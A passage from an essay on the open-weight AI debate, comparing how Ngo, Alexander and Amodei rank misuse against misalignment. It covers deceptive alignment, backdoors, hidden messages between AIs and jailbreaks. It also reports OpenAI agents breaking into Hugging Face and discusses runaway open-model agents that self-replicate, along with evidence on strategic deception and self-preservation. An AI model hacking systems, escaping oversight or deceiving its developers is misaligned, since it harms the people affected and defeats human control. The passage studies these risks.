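Whether this passes his limit depends on the estimate. If the pace of progress doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI made progress about 1.8 times as fast. But METR's figure for the change in pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. With the same 80% share, 1.4 implies that AI made progress about 1.3 times as fast. METR also measured improvement in the models, which is related but not identical to progress in algorithms. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed its early-warning threshold.

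These models were closed, and their effect depended partly on Anthropic's enormous supply of computing power. Someone who downloaded an equally good model could not speed up research nearly as much without chips to run many copies. But Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lag suggests that open models with similar skills could arrive during 2027, and large companies and governments have the chips to run many copies of them.

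Greenblatt had advised people not to put much effort into preventing such releases, because he guessed that large companies and governments would not want to allow them. That guess looks doubtful in late 2026. Moonshot has continued to publish its strongest models, and Z.ai held back GLM-5.3, which had serious hacking ability, for only two weeks. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) recommends a more cautious approach: releasing a model in stages, testing whether society is ready as well as whether the model is safe, and looking for ways to separate dangerous abilities from general intelligence. The ability to do AI research, like hacking ability, would be hard to separate because it draws on the programming ability that customers want from an open model.

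## Other grounds for ranking misuse and misalignment: Ngo, Alexander and Amodei

Greenblatt's case for publishing open models compared expected deaths with a very small reduction in the risk of AI takeover, and nobody can measure either well. Three other writers ranked the dangers without this calculation. Richard Ngo considered how powerful the people or institutions behind an AI system would be. Scott Alexander asked which disasters would be preceded by a warning. Dario Amodei put authoritarian governments ahead of both terrorists and misaligned AI.

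### Ngo on terrorists, states and "misaligned coalitions"

Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave his views on open models in a series of short posts in 2024. He started with a strong presumption in their favour, because open-source software had driven technical progress for decades and open models had helped alignment research. His long-term worry was that AI would speed up science and so lead to new weapons of mass destruction. He thought people might manage to protect power grids and computers, but human bodies would stay about as vulnerable as they are now.

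He thought people easily became too scared of terrorism, though he did not dismiss the fear that terrorists would build bioweapons with open models. He saw a more central risk in a state such as North Korea becoming able to kill billions of people. Similarly, he thought a misaligned open model might spread across the internet by itself but wouldn't gain much power by doing so. He worried more about AI systems seizing power from inside influential institutions that already relied on them.

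Ngo wrote that open models would ideally trail the frontier by a year or two, giving people time to evaluate each new danger and prepare for it. He believed they already did, and he expected closed models to matter most. If open models seemed likely to catch up, he would require developers to wait before publishing the weights, and perhaps to offer the model through an API in the meantime so that others could build it into their defences. He wanted the waiting period to be fixed because red tape and special interests could otherwise prolong it.

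By 2026 most estimates put the open-closed gap at well under a year, so Ngo's own standard had begun to support a waiting period. Z.ai voluntarily adopted a short one when it delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks. But a single fixed length would not suit every defence. A software company can often fix a flaw within weeks, while a new vaccine takes much longer, so a period long enough to prepare biological defences would be longer than necessary for a model whose only dangerous skill was hacking.

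In October 2024 he went further. Ngo (2024), in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, proposed that researchers stop dividing AI risks into misuse and misalignment. As AI systems become agents, he argued, people will misuse them by telling them to go off and do something on their own. After that first instruction, the system behaves much as it would if it had arrived at the harmful goal by itself. Many of the technical problems therefore come in pairs:

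| Misalignment problem | Misuse problem | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring what an AI system does | Monitoring what its users do | Much of the same monitoring equipment |
| Detecting a model that only pretends to share its developer's aims | Detecting a backdoor, a hidden trigger that someone has planted | Finding the rare inputs that completely change the model's behaviour |
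| AI systems passing each other hidden messages | People jailbreaking a model | Stopping an input from leading a model to do something harmful |

Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, had already found these categories unhelpful for thinking about specific scenarios. Her example was an AI system that gives a group of people what they want at the expense of future or distant resources they don't own or care about. The case is hard to put in either category because the system does as its users ask and nobody intends a disaster.

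Ngo also thought the usual categories misled policymakers, because the right policy depends on who is acting. Armed forces have probably built most of the worst bioweapons, yet people commonly describe bioweapons as a misuse problem in which a company publishes a model and terrorists use it, and conclude that companies should publish less. If the attacker is a state, Ngo argued, it will have powerful AI whether or not anyone publishes the weights. Everybody else may need open models for defence, so the threat of bioweapons is then a reason to publish more.

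He likewise said that a misaligned AI on a server in the Bahamas is a very different problem from one that a company offers to a million people or that a major military uses throughout its operations.

Ngo replaced the two categories with the "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AIs that tries to grab power illegitimately. Terrorist groups and law-breaking corporations could both be examples. Outsiders would usually not need to know whether the humans or the AIs were in charge, and he sorted the coalitions by size instead. People who fear small coalitions worry about AI spreading too widely, while people who fear large ones worry about a few organisations controlling it. He associated the first group with Democrats and the second with Republicans, and he did not want AI safety to split the same way.

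The bioweapons example works for the United States or China, which can train their own frontier models, but not for North Korea, the country Ngo had named in his earlier posts. Amodei points out in *The Adolescence of Technology* that North Korea has no significant AI industry. A published model may therefore be the best one it can get, and publication helps a state like that just as it would help a terrorist. The example also assumes that defenders gain from open models, which is more plausible for hacking than for pandemics.

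Amodei's essay, from January 2026, also gives a good reason not to worry less about small groups. Few people have had both the skill to cause a plague and the wish to do it. A person who can make a dangerous virus probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose, while the disturbed loner who wants to kill strangers usually lacks the discipline to learn how. Amodei fears that AI will give the loner the virologist's skill. If he is right, the modest record of past terrorism is a poor guide to future attacks, because it reflects a barrier that AI is removing.

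The idea of a misaligned coalition is useful for research on agents, where misuse and misalignment overlap technically, but less so for deciding whether to publish weights. Some of the people Amodei fears want to kill rather than gain power, so they fall outside Ngo's definition. The overlap in monitoring also disappears once a company publishes the weights, because it can no longer monitor the users or the model.

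### Alexander's test: would there be a warning?

In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), Alexander, a blogger who has long written about AI risk, asked the more practical question of which dangers justify a political campaign before anything has gone badly wrong.

His answer rests on his view that the public hates preparing for disasters and overreacts once they happen, which he draws from the attacks of 11 September 2001, COVID-19 and the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Early campaigns therefore take a lot of effort and earn little thanks, while campaigns after a first small disaster take almost no effort. He concludes that people should campaign early only when waiting for that first disaster would leave it too late to act.

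An AI takeover meets this condition because a superintelligent system that planned to seize power would hide its intentions until it was sure of winning, and the alignment research needed to stop it could take years. Criminals hacking with open models might do billions of dollars of damage, but Alexander expects governments to ban open weights long before the internet becomes unusable, so hacking does not meet the condition.

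He finds bioterrorism scarier but reaches the same conclusion. In Wikipedia's list of bioterrorist attacks by people outside government, the median number of deaths is zero, and classic agents such as anthrax and ricin don't spread from person to person. He argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. At that stage, he predicts, an attack with anthrax letters will kill two people instead of one, and the government will panic and ban everything.

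Alexander therefore remains neutral about open weights, although he doubts they can last. He thinks people who worry about AI takeover should state their prediction honestly and save their influence for urgent causes. They could still support good policies that happen to restrict open models, as long as they admit this effect. He also sees value in AI owned by its users instead of a few companies, and thinks its supporters deserve a chance to prove him wrong.

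He considers one counterargument stronger than the rest. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI improves so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack between the moment AI doubles an attacker's effectiveness and the moment it multiplies it by a thousand. A simple model gives an idea of the problem. If small attacks that would alarm the government occur at random, at an average rate of r a year, and this period lasts T years, the chance of getting no warning is

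e^(−rT).

| Average rate of small attacks | Period of 6 months | Period of 1 year | Period of 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One every two years | 78% | 61% | 22% |
| One a year | 61% | 37% | 5% |
| Two a year | 37% | 14% | 0.2% |

Alexander replies that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly. More frequent attacks would make a warning more likely, but perhaps not likely enough. If the rate doubled from one every two years to one a year, the chance of no warning over a one-year period would still be 37%. The rate should also include only attacks that investigators connect with AI. They might never make the connection if the attacker ran an open model privately and destroyed the computer, since no company would have a record of the conversation.

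He also expects hacking alone to get people's attention. Britain's NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks in November 2026, but it responded by calling for investment in basic defences. A government can take hacking seriously in this way without doing anything about models that help with biology.

The assumption that AI would first double the harm, and only later multiply it by a thousand, is also doubtful. Amodei notes that the best-known attackers of the past, including the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, never used a contagious agent because they couldn't make or obtain one. An attacker who moves from anthrax to a contagious virus could start a pandemic with the first success, rather than just double the number of deaths. Amodei would bet against an attack happening immediately once one becomes widely possible, partly because most disturbed people lack the patience for months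 of laboratory work. But he considers this flimsy protection, since a motive to kill as many people as possible "only has to materialize once".

Open weights also make Alexander's plan harder to carry out, because a government that stops further releases after a small disaster still can't recall the models already released. Özcan and colleagues also warn that the lack of a catastrophe so far isn't evidence of safety. If a ban came when public models only doubled an attacker's effectiveness, and every country enforced it, the damage might stay limited. But people could keep improving the models they already had, much as DeepSeek cheaply turned V3 into R1. Alexander is therefore too confident when he says that people who download a frontier model can use it but not improve it. An American ban also wouldn't bind Chinese developers.

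An AI takeover may come with more warning than Alexander assumes. The break-in at Hugging Face, one of his three examples of events that move the public, was an early sign of AI acting outside human control. Such accidents could build support for rules on misaligned AI, as he expects small attacks to do for rules on misuse. His better reason for acting early is that alignment research takes time. Nobody can produce a reliable way to align AI within days of an accident, though a government can announce a ban that quickly.

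### Amodei and the industry letter

Amodei's ranking appeared during a dispute over Chinese models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had come close to the best American models in July 2026 at much lower cost, and some American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models. On 24 July a group of technology companies published a letter against restrictions. NVIDIA's copy lists 25 signatories, including Meta and Hugging Face. More than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Google and OpenAI joined late, and Anthropic did not sign.

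The signatories argued that open weights make AI cheaper, increase competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They conceded that nobody can control weights after release, and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they thought defenders needed models as good as the attackers', and that openness "may be one of the most important paths to AI safety and security". They wrote that closed models could fail in ways outsiders couldn't detect, and that relying on a few of them would create single points of failure. This is a stronger claim than the marginal-risk argument of 2024, which was only that open models added little danger.

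Anthropic published Amodei's reply on 27 July. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He then described two "nightmare scenarios". His main concern was that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it to gain permanent military superiority or for extreme repression. His secondary concern was that people would misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models would have serious alignment problems.

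Amodei's primary concern is also a form of misuse, but by a state. In the January essay he had written that people should worry about AI as a means of seizing power, "likely substantially more so" than about destruction by small groups. He ranked the possible culprits by severity: the Chinese Communist Party, democracies competitive in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. Amodei and Ngo agree that large actors are the greater danger, but they disagree about whether anyone can keep powerful AI from a hostile state. Ngo assumes that such states will have it regardless, while Amodei thinks China can't overtake the United States without American chips.

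Whether a model's weights are published hardly matters to Amodei's primary concern, because the most dangerous model might be one that a company trained in secret for the Chinese army. Publication does matter to his secondary concern, but he argued that a ban on business use would do little to stop terrorists, because they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

He instead asked the United States to stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, crack down on smuggling, and deter industrial-scale distillation, which he thinks can bring Chinese models within a few months of American ones but not ahead of them. He also asked for mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release.

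Amodei also disputed the letter's argument about safety. He thought wide access was at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders, particularly in biology. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while even a very fast vaccine programme would take years to protect everyone. He wanted tests to settle such questions.

Mandatory testing is a better answer to misuse than a ban based on a model's nationality, but it leaves several problems unsolved. If models had to pass a test before release, open models that failed would in effect be banned. Alexander complained that Amodei had supported open models without dangerous capabilities when the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Testers would also have to consider what capabilities other people could add to a model after release, and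 OpenAI had considered this for gpt-oss. Amodei accepted that testing would have to be global, including in China. He thought China might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest, but he was asking for its help while trying to deny it chips.

Anthropic earned its money from closed models, so it had a commercial interest in the debate over open-weight AI. The company reached a valuation of $965 billion in May and was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, accused it of using safety to defend its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Amodei acknowledged that a ban on open-weight AI would protect American AI companies from competition but said that this had never been his goal.

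That answer is fairly convincing about the ban, since he opposed the measure that would have helped Anthropic most directly. It is less convincing about distillation, because a crackdown would protect Anthropic's revenue whether or not it helped national security. The Next Web (2026) reports that Anthropic had accused Alibaba's Qwen laboratory of using 25,000 fake accounts to collect 29 million exchanges with Claude. The White House had also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, which, The Next Web notes, made Anthropic the company with the clearest commercial injury.

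Mandatory testing would impose costs on Anthropic too. The company had backed a Massachusetts bill that required independent tests every six months and let the state sue companies that did not comply, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). OpenAI endorsed a version without these provisions. The letter's signatories also had commercial interests, since Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and many of the start-ups build products on those models. Both sides' motives are reasons to check their safety claims, but they don't show which claims are right.

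A deeper objection to Amodei's ranking is that it assumes people can control AI. A dictator can use powerful AI to dominate the world only if the AI does what he wants. If nobody knows how to align such systems, a race between the United States and China could end in loss of control whichever country wins. Mowshowitz supports chip controls but wrote in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that an aggressively adversarial framing was unlikely to lead to good outcomes. He also criticised Amodei for using "autonomy risks" to mean that AI might take over and kill everyone. Amodei has argued that a larger American lead would leave more time for safety work. Chip controls might therefore reduce both dangers, but only if the leading companies use the time that way.

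The day after his statement, Amodei signed another letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, with more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies. The signatories requested American support for international tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development (quoted in Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). The letter concerned AI systems that help build their successors, and most of that work happens inside the companies that employed the signatories.

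### Could an open model escape control?

Many people who worry about loss of control see those companies as the source of the danger. Ngo expected rogue open models to gain little power. Alexander notes that nobody knows how to align advanced AI yet, so open-weight hobbyists would not be undermining a solution the big companies already have. He adds that if the companies do succeed, their aligned models will have about six months to warn people and prepare before open models catch up. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* similarly discusses open weights mainly as a matter of misuse, and links loss of control to developers who use AI to automate their own research and oversight.

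The break-in at Hugging Face fits this view, because the agents ran on closed models, one of them stronger than anything OpenAI had released. They moved around the internet for more than four days beforehand and carried out over 17,600 hacking actions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026).

However, a similar accident with an open model could be harder to deal with. Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI identified its own models as responsible five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. If a hobbyist had left an agent running on a downloaded model, no company would have had records to check, and the hobbyist might never have noticed.

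Careless operators can also run an open model without the filters and monitors that companies use. The model may have passed through several developers before reaching the operator, and Casper and colleagues point out that any of those developers could have introduced a harmful behaviour.

With enough careless operators, even unlikely accidents become probable. Suppose 10,000 people run unsupervised agents on an open model, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of letting one get out of control. The chance that this happens to at least one of them is

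1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%.

Most of these accidents would be minor. A runaway agent on a few rented chips stops when the owner notices or the money runs out, unless it can copy itself to other machines. A closed model would first have to steal its own weights, while an open model's weights are already available to download. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes agents that people deliberately send out to spread from agents that spread on their own initiative, and notes that the barriers fall as open models improve.

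The evidence about whether AI systems would do this on their own initiative is thin. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. Three reviewers judged whether each study measured what it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its findings would hold outside the laboratory. If a study clearly failed on any of these, they classed its evidence as speculative.

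They found the overall evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning it pointed towards the danger but had serious limitations. The label is not an estimate of probability. The evidence on deception was the broadest. They had only two studies on autonomous replication, which pointed in opposite directions, so they rated that evidence speculative. None of the 19 studies was very realistic, and researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous abilities both realistically and responsibly. The review covered only models available up to mid-2025, which the best open models of late 2026 have long surpassed.

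Ngo and Alexander are probably right that the first AI system able to resist human control would appear inside a leading company, which has the strongest models and the most chips. But Alexander's six months help only if the companies' own models are aligned, and even then the open models would not be safe. If a company published a perfectly aligned model, some people who downloaded it would still train the alignment out, for profit, out of curiosity or by mistake. Somebody would then have to keep finding and stopping the runaway copies for as long as people kept running them.
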